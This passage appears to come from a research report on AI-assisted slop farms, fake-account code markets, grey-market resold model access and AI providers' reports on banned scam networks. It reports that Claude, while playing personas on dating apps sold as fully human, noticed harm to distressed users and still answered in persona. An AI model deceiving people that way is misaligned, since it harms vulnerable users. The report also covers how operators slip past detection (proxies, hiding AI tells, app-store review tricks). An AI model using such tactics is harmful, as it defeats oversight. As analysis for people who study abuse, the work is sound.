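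Someone who tests opinions this way will keep whichever one gets the most clicks, often one that provokes anger. Political content is therefore a poor way for an AI provider to identify a farm, since a sincere campaigner may write about immigration every day. High volume combined with rapid changes of subject is a better signal, such as posts about immigration on Monday, a dying footballer on Tuesday and a rescued dog on Wednesday.

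### Where the makers and audiences are

Most evidence of where these farms operate comes from Facebook, which shows the country of the people who manage some pages. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes at least 500 pages and 39 websites that pose as small American newsrooms. Facebook disclosed locations for only 119 of the pages, and 56 of those had at least one administrator in Cambodia. Domain records listed a registrant's location for eight of the websites, and all eight locations were in Cambodia's Siem Reap province.

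*Revealed*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined 11 pages that published invented stories about British politicians. Ten had at least one manager apparently based in Vietnam, though Full Fact could not independently verify the locations. The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) describes another Vietnam-based network, aimed at Australians.

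| Makers' apparent base | Audience | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Canada, United States, Britain, Europe | Lavigne and colleagues |
| Vietnam | Belgium, Netherlands, Sweden, Poland, United States | Lead Stories |
| Vietnam | Britain | Full Fact |
| Vietnam | Australia | The Star |
| Cambodia | United States | Center for the Study of Organized Hate |
| Sri Lanka | Britain | ISD |
| Pakistan | Britain | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
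| India, Vietnam, Philippines | Mainly the United States, on one page shown by a coach | 404 Media |
| China | Speakers of French, Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian, Swedish and other languages | Tang and Wikström |
| Unknown | Speakers of English and Russian | DFRLab |

Advertising rates explain much of this pattern. Advertisers pay by the thousand views, and pay more to reach people with more to spend. Abhishek tells his students that a page with American traffic can earn more from fewer views. At hypothetical rates of five dollars per thousand views in the United States and fifty cents in India, 100,000 American views would earn as much as a million Indian ones. The maker then spends the money where wages are low. In Britain, 1,400 dollars is less than a month's full-time pay at the minimum wage, so the same page would have paid a British maker poorly.

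Operators have reasons besides rates to seek audiences abroad. Sooriyapura also values British readers because they respond readily to political topics, and a Chinese influencer told Tang and Wikström that China's short-video market was nearly full. Poor English held back the Indonesian follower sellers, but a model can now translate and narrate well enough to hold a foreign audience. Some Chinese operators take popular videos from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, add an AI translation and post them on TikTok. Some of these videos get millions of views despite clumsy dubbing.

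The table probably exaggerates how much of the business targets foreign audiences. Canadian researchers look for pages aimed at Canadians, and British journalists look for pages that anger the British. None of the investigators in the table looked for Vietnamese slop made for Vietnamese readers. Abhishek recommended his first example, the picture of the starving man, for Indian audiences because he considers them emotional.

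### Which AI tools they used

The man in Pakistan mentioned Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Google's image generator Whisk. A tutorial he sent the Bureau used three companies' products for a single video. Its presenter asked Google's Gemini for trending news, pasted the summary about the US-Iran war into CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and had OpenAI's ChatGPT make the thumbnail. Neither the news query to Google nor the image request to OpenAI would have looked suspicious, and neither company could see the video being assembled.

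Full Fact could identify Google's tools without an interview because some of the pictures still had Gemini's visible mark in the corner, and others contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google puts into content from its AI tools. The watermark showed which company's tool had made a picture, but not which customer had asked for it.

Other investigations give less evidence of which AI tools farms use. At least one of the YouTube channels DFRLab investigated left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions. This shows that a language model wrote the text and that nobody read it before publication, but DFRLab does not name the model. The study of fans' football videos counted 193 mentions of AI tools in captions, and the most popular tool, the video generator Seedance, had only 37. Farms may use a similarly wide range of tools.

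### Junk or misuse

A farm's output can be worthless without breaking an AI provider's rules. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Slop Matters* that slop meets a real demand, because people want more content than humans can supply, and that it has its own aesthetic value. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) object in their reply, *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, that the paper neglects the social and technical setting in which slop circulates. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, whose channel shows AI-generated kittens, told a reporter that the work was creative and fun (MPR News, 2025).

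A provider doesn't need to settle that argument, because its rules do not depend on the quality of the kitten content. The tools named above come mostly from Google, OpenAI and xAI, which set their own rules, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* can serve as a standard for comparison. Under that policy, Garilao's kittens look acceptable. So do the dancing pets common on TikTok, even at fifty videos a week, unless the maker posts them in a way that amounts to spam.

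The Cambodian network would clearly violate the policy, which forbids networks of sites that hide their common source, because its 39 websites posed as separate American newsrooms. The Vietnamese networks would probably violate it for the same reason. The largest farms would therefore break an AI provider's rules as well as a social platform's, contrary to the popular idea that slop farms break only the platform's.

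A post on one of the pages Full Fact investigated claimed that Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, had bought a failing kennel and rescued 47 dogs. The post got 40,000 likes and loves. Meta removed pages that published such stories, citing its policies on harmful misinformation and inauthentic behaviour. But a request to an AI model for a touching story about a politician and some dogs could come from a satirist or a novelist. It becomes deceptive only when somebody publishes the answer as news, which the model's provider does not see.

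Anthropic's rule against getting around other platforms' terms could let it act in more cases, depending on how strictly it reads the rule. For example, Meta may reduce or refuse payment for inflammatory content about immigration. A user who asks a model to reword such a post so that Meta's systems will miss it is evading Meta's terms, and the request itself is the evidence. Anthropic has much less evidence of evasion when a user only asks for the post.

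Outsiders who find a published page could report it to the AI companies whose tools made the pictures, which might be able to match the posts to prompts in their own records. Full Fact and the Bureau both reported pages to Meta, which took them down, but neither mentions telling the AI companies.

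## Price data on fake accounts and resold access

Herman and the other follower sellers could tell Lindquist what they charged, but each knew only a small part of the market. Businesses that help people open fake accounts publish their prices and stock online, often in machine-readable form, and these lists cover far more of the market. A team at the University of Cambridge has collected them since July 2024.

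*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) as a daily record of prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The index tracks the price of the text-message code that most platforms require before they open an account. The buyer signs up with a phone number that the vendor controls and pays for the one code the vendor passes on, without handling the SIM card.

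### How the index works

The researchers found seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic and examined the top ten. Five of these supply the price index, according to COTSI's *Methodology*. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives the number as four at any one time, with others in reserve. The team wanted vendors whose prices and stock anyone could download for free, which ruled out some large sellers that require a login to see them. It also held back vendors that it suspected of reselling other vendors' codes, though it seems to have kept one that it suspected of this in its notes.

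A script records the price and the number of codes on offer for each combination of platform and country. The index is the average of these prices, weighted by each vendor's stock. For example, if one vendor offers 9,000 codes at 10 cents and another offers 1,000 at 60 cents, the index is 15 cents, whereas a simple average would be 35. A large stock of cheap codes that nobody wants would pull the index down.

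### Why a Japanese code costs more than a British one

Between 25 July 2024 and 27 July 2025, a code cost an average of 4.93 US dollars in Japan, 3.24 in Australia, 0.26 in the United States, 0.10 in Britain and 0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Comparing countries cannot separate these two causes well. Price changes within one country after a new SIM law would be a better test.

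A British verification code can cost as little as ten cents because the vendor uses the same SIM card many times. A number that has already received a code from Facebook can still receive one from Uber or a dating app. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, explains that one card can serve hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost on the popular ones and profit from the rest. If a card costs five dollars and the vendor sells one code from it for each of a hundred platforms at ten cents apiece, the card brings in ten dollars. OpenAI's cap of three verifications per number limits what the vendor earns from OpenAI accounts, but the vendor can still sell codes from the same number for the other ninety-nine platforms.

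Vendors can also use virtual numbers, which they buy by the thousand from companies that supply phone numbers to businesses. These are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies the supplier, and many platforms have learned to block them. A number on an ordinary carrier's SIM card is much harder to tell from a normal customer's. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts worked with one large vendor and more than 90 percent with another. Dek attributes much of the difference to whether the numbers were virtual or on physical SIMs.

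Codes with a lower price can therefore cost more per account. At a 21 percent success rate, a buyer needs nearly five codes for each account, so the unreliable vendor is cheaper only if it charges less than about a quarter of the reliable vendor's price. The index does not adjust for success rates, and the two rates come from one platform in one country.

Prices also vary by platform. The global average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, but $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram.

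### Prices before elections

The Cambridge team also looked at prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp, but the team found no link between prices and elections for Facebook or Instagram.

The researchers' explanation is that WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign that wants to pass as local has to buy local numbers. A Facebook account opened in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it came from. The difference between the platforms supports this explanation, because a general shortage of SIM cards would probably have raised Facebook prices too. But tighter checks by WhatsApp and Telegram before elections could produce the same pattern, and the index doesn't record who bought the codes. The 15 percent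 rise also adds only about 15 cents to a WhatsApp code at the average price.

### Codes for AI accounts

COTSI lists OpenAI among the platforms for which vendors sell codes, in the same group as cloud services such as Amazon Web Services. Neither the methodology nor Cambridge's summary of the results gives the price of an OpenAI code. If it is between the prices for Instagram and WhatsApp, the ten-person scam office would pay between 4 and 41 dollars for the codes to open forty API accounts. The office would not have to find its own mobile numbers, and it might not need codes at all for ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

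The office could also use a phone number from a country where numbers are cheap. The people it messages never see the number that opened the AI account, so in this respect the account is more like one on Facebook than one on WhatsApp. Japan's high prices may therefore give little protection to a provider that accepts numbers from many countries.

### The cost of a thousand accounts

If the vendor charges for failed codes, the cost of each verified account is the price of a code divided by the success rate. If half of the codes work, an operator who wants 1,000 accounts has to buy about 2,000 codes.

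| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one code | $0.10 | $4.93 |
| Cost of 2,000 codes | $200 | $9,860 |
| Cost per working account | $0.20 | $9.86 |
| Paid clicks needed to recover it, at $0.0012 each | 167 | 8,217 |

The last row uses the lowest rate that DigiLabour reported for click workers in Brazil. A British account would earn back its price in under six hours at 30 actions an hour, the pace that one Brazilian site recommends as safe. A Japanese account would take more than eleven days without a break at that pace, so few people would open one for that kind of work.

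A scammer who takes 1,000 dollars from one victim could buy 5,000 of the British accounts or about 100 of the Japanese ones. Expensive phone numbers can therefore make paid clicking unprofitable while hardly affecting fraud, at least if the scammer doesn't need many accounts for each victim. The example leaves out proxies, devices and wages, which may well cost more than the codes.

### Likes, views and comments in bulk

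An operator who already has accounts may also buy fake engagement to make them look popular. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has been buying such engagement since 2019 to test how much of it platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, in which researchers bought from ten sellers in autumn 2025. They published 126 posts on seven platforms and ordered likes, comments, views, shares and followers for them. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered the orders.

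Ten euros would buy 156,000 views on X. In an earlier round of tests, which COTSI cites, the same money bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments on a typical post. A comment cost five euro cents, fifty times as much as a like, presumably because somebody had to write it. In a separate test on advertisements in 2025, 17,442 comments cost 121 euros, or about 0.7 cents each. Cheap machine-written text could explain part of the drop, but the two tests are hard to compare. Sellers also delivered more than three times as many Instagram comments as the researchers had ordered, which inflated Instagram's share of the 2025 comments.

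Across three markets, the average price of a finished account was 0.8 euro cents for Instagram, 1.3 for X and 71.5 for VKontakte, the Russian social network. The Instagram price is about a tenth of COTSI's average price for the code alone. Perhaps the sellers used the cheapest phone numbers or opened the accounts with email addresses. Either way, a buyer who does not care where an account comes from can pay much less than the index suggests, so the 200 dollars in the British example may be too high.

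The content is also cheap. The researchers built a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote posts, an image service illustrated them and other software published them, with no human involvement after setup. They estimate that an operator could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos for ten euros.

### From list prices to sales

A vendor may never sell a code at its list price. Stock figures are no better as a measure of trade, since a reseller can list codes that another vendor also lists. Payment records come closer to actual sales. The researchers paid their ten sellers in cryptocurrency, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced the payments. It traced four to addresses it could link to a seller. The other six went to the wallets of payment companies, which mix many customers' money.

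One of the four sellers, apparently based in Russia, received 681 payments worth 265,261 dollars between September 2023 and October 2025. That is about 10,200 dollars a month, or two-thirds of Herman's turnover in Tangerang. The average payment was about 390 dollars, which seems more likely to be a reseller topping up an account than a shop buying a thousand followers. Another seller received 1,307 payments, averaging about 95 dollars. Both sellers' totals probably understate their revenue, because a seller can use many addresses.

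The payments do not identify the buyers. The University of Cambridge team believes that the biggest vendors of codes have many customers in China and Russia, noting that these vendors often use those countries' payment systems. That is a reasonable guess about where customers live, but it does not show how many are scammers, follower sellers or people who want a second account.

Price lists also omit how long an account lasts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked the accounts that had delivered their orders and found that an average of 50.4 percent were gone after five weeks. The figure was 4 percent on TikTok, 82 percent on X and 96 percent on VKontakte. If half of the accounts in the worked example disappeared, each remaining account would have cost 40 cents in Britain and 19.72 dollars in Japan. Accounts that sit unused, or that a scammer uses for private conversations, might last longer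 than accounts that have just liked a stranger's post.

### Resold access to AI models

An operator can buy access from a reseller without opening an account with an AI provider. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes an open trade in access to Anthropic's models at as little as 10 percent of the official price. A banned operator who switched to such a service could pay less than before the ban.

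Discounts this large are hard to explain by efficiency. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* attributes them to using stolen credentials, substituting other models, and selling customers' prompts and answers as training data. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds abused free trials, stolen credit cards and chargebacks, in which a buyer uses the service and then has the bank reverse the payment. Free access has also become a source of supply. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access for use by other software, 93 percent of them dating from 2026.

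Customers cannot easily check which model answers them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them in late 2025. They fingerprinted each service by sending it questions and comparing the style of its answers with that of known models. Of 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed the test. In a controlled trial, the method wrongly failed 3 percent of honest services, so error probably does not explain most of the failures.

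A matching fingerprint did not guarantee good service either. The fingerprint of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but the model got about 37 percent of questions right on a medical exam through each of them, compared with 84 percent when the researchers used it directly. The researchers suspect the resellers had cut the model's thinking time to save money.

Across the 24 combinations, price did not predict how far accuracy fell, though with so few cases a moderate effect could have gone undetected. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. It also charged about seven times the official price for an older Gemini model. Four of the 17 resellers had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, so customers who paid in advance might also have lost their unspent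 money.

A larger test in October 2026 gives some reason to distrust low prices. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 20 resellers. They asked questions that the real models usually get right and cheaper ones often get wrong. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results from the official service, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100.

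The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues tested whether price predicted the loss of accuracy at three resellers, while Wu and colleagues compared groups of resellers that they had not chosen at random. Passing Wu and colleagues' test does not prove that a reseller is honest. When they replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper related model GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the switch only 4 percent of the time.

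Some resellers also reported more usage than the official service did. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and for one question OpenAI counted 36 input tokens where three resellers counted about 4,400. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions that the reseller added, or false accounting. The researchers could check the account balance at one of the three, and confirmed that it charged for the extra tokens. It billed most of them at a reduced rate, but the input still cost about 17 times what 36 tokens would have cost at that reseller's own prices. A fixed surcharge like this matters most to someone who sends many short requests, such as a scam office translating one-line messages, though it is still less than a tenth of a cent per request.

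Wu and colleagues left out resellers that take only cryptocurrency or have no English website, which probably excludes much of the Chinese market that ChinaTalk describes. Nobody has shown how often customers in that market get the model they paid for. Many low-skill operators may not care if they get a weaker one, because a small model can translate "I had a long day at the hospital" well enough. A scam office that bought "GPT-5" from a reseller could have been using an open-weight model instead, in which case OpenAI would never have seen its messages.

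## Providers' reports on scam and spam operations

Providers can see what operators type into their models, information missing from price indexes and from journalists' tracing of Facebook pages. OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of some of the operations they have shut down. Because the companies choose which cases to describe and are reporting misuse of their own products, their conclusions need more checking than their observations.

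### A scam network in Poipet

In July 2026 OpenAI described a network of ChatGPT accounts it had banned earlier that year. It thinks the users were in or around Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. News reports have repeatedly linked Poipet to scam compounds, which are guarded sites where scam companies employ and house their workers.

The network ran four kinds of fraud at once, with workers posing as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling website staff offering bonuses, and police officers collecting fines for serious crimes. These frauds often overlapped. A worker might build trust through a dating profile and then recommend a fake scheme for trading cryptocurrency or gold. A provider that looked for romance scams and investment scams separately could mistake one operation for two.

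OpenAI divides a scam into the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). The Poipet workers used ChatGPT for all three. In the sting, they told people to pay an activation fee or a fake fine and send a screenshot of the transfer as proof.

OpenAI found the accounts through a lead from WhatsApp, and the users' administrative work showed what kind of organisation they belonged to. They kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. They also translated discussions about visa overstays and recruitment bonuses, and made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and a work permit. A freelance translator might innocently translate flirtatious messages, but would have no reason to record colleagues' fines.

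OpenAI does not say how many accounts it banned. Judging by the scammers' messages, the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

### More than twenty dating apps

Unlike the Poipet workers, who used a model to help them write, a software studio in China had one do most of the writing. According to Anthropic, the studio built more than 20 dating apps with Claude, advertised them as fully human, and then had Claude play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages.

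That is about 169,000 messages a day, and at most about 94 per person over the two weeks. A typist writing one message a minute for ten hours a day would produce 600, so the studio would have needed about 280 typists to match that.

About three-quarters of the profiles a user sees on the apps are Claude personas, and the rest belong to real people. Each message uses up part of a quota, which the user can refill by buying coins. When a user matches with a persona, it replies automatically and follows a fixed sequence of conversational stages. If the user asks for a video call, it makes an excuse. The studio's software also fakes likes and visitors, plays pre-recorded video when no real person is free, and records whether the user has begun to suspect that they are talking to a bot.

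The real people were gig workers whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, call and follow. They did what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video or following a customer back on social media, which made the other profiles more believable. They did not have to write replies, because a small model from another company suggested three and the worker tapped one. If the ratio of three personas to one person held across the network, there were about 1,600 workers, but Anthropic gives no count.

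This studio sold coins, so it presumably took small sums from many people, whereas a romance scammer tries to take a large sum from a few. Anthropic does not report the studio's income or how much its customers lost.

Anthropic also does not say how it first noticed the studio. The evidence it lists is mostly shared infrastructure. The studio's requests passed through a proxy server in the United States, and most of its accounts belonged to reseller networks, which Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often catch. The studio made more effort to deceive Apple and Google than Anthropic. Part of the apps' interface became active only while an app store was reviewing them, and the studio varied the names in the code to hide the apps' similarity from the stores.

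### Why reading single exchanges failed

An app that runs on a model usually sends it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the app's users do not see. A company that sells AI companions might tell the model to play a 29-year-old nurse who likes hiking, and to stay in character. The dating studio's prompt was much like this. Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money, and that Claude stayed in persona in practically every exchange Anthropic sampled.

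Claude could send the same message to a customer of an honest companion app, who knows that the nurse is software, and to the man in Ohio, who had read in his app's advertising that everybody on it was human. Only the man in Ohio would have been deceived, and the advertising that misled him was not part of the conversation.

Anthropic may be a little generous to itself here, because the prompt contained hints. It told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. Someone who knows their companion is software has little reason to ask for a video call. These instructions still don't prove fraud, since a role-play service might use similar wording to preserve an illusion its customers enjoy. But missing information was not the whole problem, because in a few of the sampled exchanges, some with users who had disclosed a serious illness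 or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning before answering and still answered in persona.

Outside researchers have found the same weakness in automatic filters. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, ran romance-scam conversations through Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, and none of the three flagged a single conversation. These filters mainly look for explicit harms such as hate speech or harassment, so the result is little evidence of how a detector built for fraud would perform. But it does show that a provider cannot expect a general filter to notice a scam that consists of weeks of friendly conversation.

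Comparing exchanges would have revealed more, because thousands of characters followed the same stages and avoided the same requests. But a large, honest companion service could produce a similar pattern, so an investigator would still need to find the app and read how its operator described it to customers.

### A fake dating agency and a fake law firm

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a partly automated operation from Cambodia that posed as Klub Romantis, a dating agency for Indonesian men. Paid advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where staff and software both handled the conversation. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete increasingly expensive "missions".

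In one letter, scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data error that did not exist. OpenAI's caption gives the amount as 12,000 dollars, but it is closer to 1,200. That is more than four months' pay at the factory minimum wage reported in Rasidi's study of Indonesian political posters.

This operation was easy to recognise because its staff used ChatGPT for administrative work. One user who asked for tax advice gave his occupation as "scammer". Staff also had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each target, the assigned worker and the "kill" value, which was the amount they hoped to take from the target in the final payment.

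The same report covers a Cambodian operation that offered to recover scam victims' money. Investigators could follow the operation through its personas, because some invented attorneys appeared at more than one of its at least six fake law firms. OpenAI also found no sign that the attorneys were licensed, and some of the firms' street addresses did not seem to exist. The chats alone would have revealed less, since the scammers mostly asked for translations, sometimes into "American English" or the style of a lawyer.

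### Text messages and comment spam

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. A centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. A Nigerian operation asked the model how to advertise to wealthy people in Latin America and how to hide its own location. It also had the model check its advertisements against a platform's rules.

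One of the Cambodian networks, which sent texts in bulk to American numbers, happened to text an OpenAI investigator. The message led to a WhatsApp group in which an "investment expert" and several supposed investors chatted about trading. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block. In this case a single exchange was suspicious, because one user was writing the lines of half a dozen people who would later appear as separate members of a group. A fiction writer might also write lines for several characters, but probably not as WhatsApp messages about investment returns.

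An earlier Cambodian network had also texted an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that the network offered people more than five dollars for a single TikTok like, while some sellers charge less than ten dollars for a thousand. The same employers' names appeared repeatedly in different ChatGPT conversations. Users also alternated between translating incoming messages into Chinese and translating replies from Chinese. This pattern would remain even if they reworded the messages, but an exporter who writes to foreign customers would produce it too.

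The June 2025 report also describes comment spam from the Philippines, which OpenAI connected to a marketing company, Comm&Sense. The company had ChatGPT read posts about Philippine politics, suggest themes for replies, and write many comments of up to ten words. Most of the comments praised President Marcos or criticised Vice-President Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts with at most ten followers posted them, as did Facebook accounts that typically had no friends.

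Comm&Sense also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for this service. The pitches mentioned five TikTok channels that the operation had created, and OpenAI's investigators found all five. The customer may have got little for the money. None of the comments OpenAI identified received ten or more likes, replies or shares, and most received none. The company generated several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one news post. Comm&Sense tried several times to return after the ban.

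OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published a year later, covers no scams, but one of its two cases seems to involve another contractor. The report traces a set of accounts to what was probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team posed as Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills, and also had little success.

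### Leads between companies

WhatsApp can see that an account is contacting many strangers, but encryption normally prevents it from reading the messages. An AI provider can read the messages a scammer drafts with its model, and often the target's replies, but cannot see who receives the messages. Either company might hesitate to act on its own evidence alone, which is probably why a lead from WhatsApp was so useful in the Poipet case.

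In 2025, OpenAI and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, exchanged information on scammers, which helped with further investigations. In one case, after WhatsApp closed fake investment groups, OpenAI saw the scammers generate messages telling their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

Individuals can supply leads too. Anthropic learned from an independent researcher about a Telegram bot that sold help with romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users (Anthropic, 2025). The bot offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ" (emotional intelligence) model. Anthropic later likened the dating-app network to this case.

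In the dating-app case, Anthropic passed details to other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and to Apple and Google. Apple and Google could remove the apps from their stores, whereas Anthropic could only cut off the studio's access to the model that wrote the messages. Anthropic does not say whether either company removed the apps.

Published reports can also serve as leads. OpenAI says a detailed report by Anthropic enabled it to link an influence operation Anthropic had disrupted to one OpenAI had banned the year before. Operators can also learn from these reports what investigators look for. One Cambodian network told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which people online had been discussing as a sign of machine-written text. A scam office would find it much harder to do without translations or staff rosters, although it can move that work to a separate account.

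### Efficiency or new capability

OpenAI says that all the scam operations it banned in roughly the first nine months of 2025 used AI mainly for scale and efficiency. It makes a stronger claim about hackers, saying that its models gave them no new capability. The providers have reasons to describe their products' effects in a particular way, so these claims are worth testing against evidence from elsewhere.

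Much of that evidence supports OpenAI's account. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, mainly in Southeast Asia, between 2022 and 2025. New workers received detailed scripts and training in manipulation. One Malaysian survivor recalled being able to just copy and paste. Workers like these were already following other people's instructions before scam operations began using models to carry them out faster.

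Good text also does little for an operation that cannot reach anyone. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The difference was probably due to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Targeted advertisements seem to have mattered more than wording for the fake dating agency.

Efficiency is a weaker explanation for using AI to translate. The network that offered five dollars for a like translated between Chinese and languages including Kinyarwanda, Swahili and Haitian Creole. An office in Cambodia would have trouble finding many people who speak Kinyarwanda. Anthropic similarly argued that the Telegram bot let people write persuasive messages in languages they did not speak well. Older translation software could do some of this, but its stilted phrasing is more likely to arouse suspicion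 in a love letter than in an invoice.

Gressel and colleagues also compared a model directly with a person. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was a language model set up to text like a person. The participants trusted the model significantly more (p < 0.01) and complied with 46 percent of its requests, against 18 percent for the human partner. These percentages are rough because the sample was small, and the study lasted only a week, whereas such scams take weeks or months. But if the result holds up, the model is better than a human worker at gaining trust, the central task of the job, as well as faster.

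The size of the productivity gain from using a model also matters. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff, or about 261 people, wrote messages to make first contact and build trust. The rest were senior people who took the money or ran the business. If a model doubled what each message writer could do, the division could handle the same number of targets with about 130 fewer people. If it replaced all the message writers, about 39 people would remain, and they would not need a compound. According to the paper, compounds are expensive and police can raid them.

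OpenAI's claim therefore fits the offices it describes, where people still ran the scam and used a model to help with their messages. It fits the dating apps poorly, because there the model held the conversations and the studio hired people for the parts that required a face. A large enough team of typists could have done the model's work, but the studio didn't need to hire one.

### What the reports leave out

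Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI reported on just over 40 networks of all kinds between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. Even if few of the millions of accounts that Anthropic bans every half-year are connected to scams, the published cases must be a very small part of the total.

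News value affects which operations providers publicize. OpenAI's disclosures in August and October 2026 were about foreign influence campaigns, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A fake think tank is more newsworthy than another investment scam from Cambodia, and it may also do more political damage. The absence of scams from those disclosures doesn't show whether scams became rarer.

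Providers' reports also overrepresent behavior that makes an operation easier to detect. Suppose that 100 scam offices use a model, and that 20 of them do their payroll in the same accounts as their scams. Investigators catch half of those 20, because the payroll is revealing, but only one in twenty of the other 80. Of the 14 offices caught, ten, or 71 percent, did their payroll in those accounts. A reader of the reports would conclude that most scam offices do this, although only 20 percent do.

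The same bias may affect the efficiency claim. A scam office with many workers leaves rosters, records of fines and dormitory lists in its accounts with the provider. A fully automated operation needs few of these and can look like a role-play service. Providers may therefore catch the offices more easily and underestimate how much AI has changed the business. Anthropic's preference for novel cases has the opposite effect. Nobody can correct for either bias without knowing how many operations went unnoticed.

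The evidence is weakest on harm. For the fake dating agency, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed. Their messages suggested that they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but workers with quotas may exaggerate their results to their managers. In the dating-app case, Anthropic could count messages and people, but the count of 25,000 people includes anyone who exchanged a few messages and deleted the app. Victims' complaints or bank records would be better evidence, but AI providers do not normally have either.

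OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. This is encouraging, but it compares numbers of uses and does not measure the money involved. A scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people, while a cautious person may check ten messages that would never have fooled her. The estimate also cannot include scams that OpenAI did not recognise, such as one that looked like role-play.

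### Workers who cannot leave

Some of the people behind the banned accounts may themselves be victims of a crime. In the Poipet case, OpenAI found conversations about apparent detention, escape attempts, and whether trafficked workers could be prosecuted for the scams, but it could not determine any individual's circumstances. Some users at the centre in Myanmar asked about the penalties for running online scams, which either a captive worker or a manager might want to know.

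Gressel and colleagues spoke to 115 low-level workers, most of whom had survived trafficking. Companies threatened them with violence if they missed their quotas and kept them in debt with inflated charges, billing one worker for "breathing seaside air". The researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and survivors' networks, so they cannot say what share of all scam workers are captives. But the interviews and the Poipet accounts both describe debts, fines and wage deductions.

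A provider should still ban accounts run by captive workers, because the scams' victims are losing their savings. But the threat of a ban cannot deter these workers, who are not free to stop and may be punished if losing an account makes them miss a quota. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports what happened to any worker after a ban. A provider can hope to deter only the owners, who care about the cost of replacing accounts and the risk of arrest.

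Referring a case to the police needs more care than banning an account. The name or photograph on the account may belong to a captive, and the person who profits may never have logged in. Gressel and colleagues also report that compound managers arrange protection from local authorities, so sending a worker's details to the local police might put that worker in more danger. It would be safer to send the case to investigators outside the area, say clearly that it shows signs of trafficking, and include the records of debts and fines. Those records could help convict a manager and support a worker's claim to have acted under duress. OpenAI says it shared information on the Poipet network with the relevant authorities, but it doesn't say which authorities or whether it included those records.

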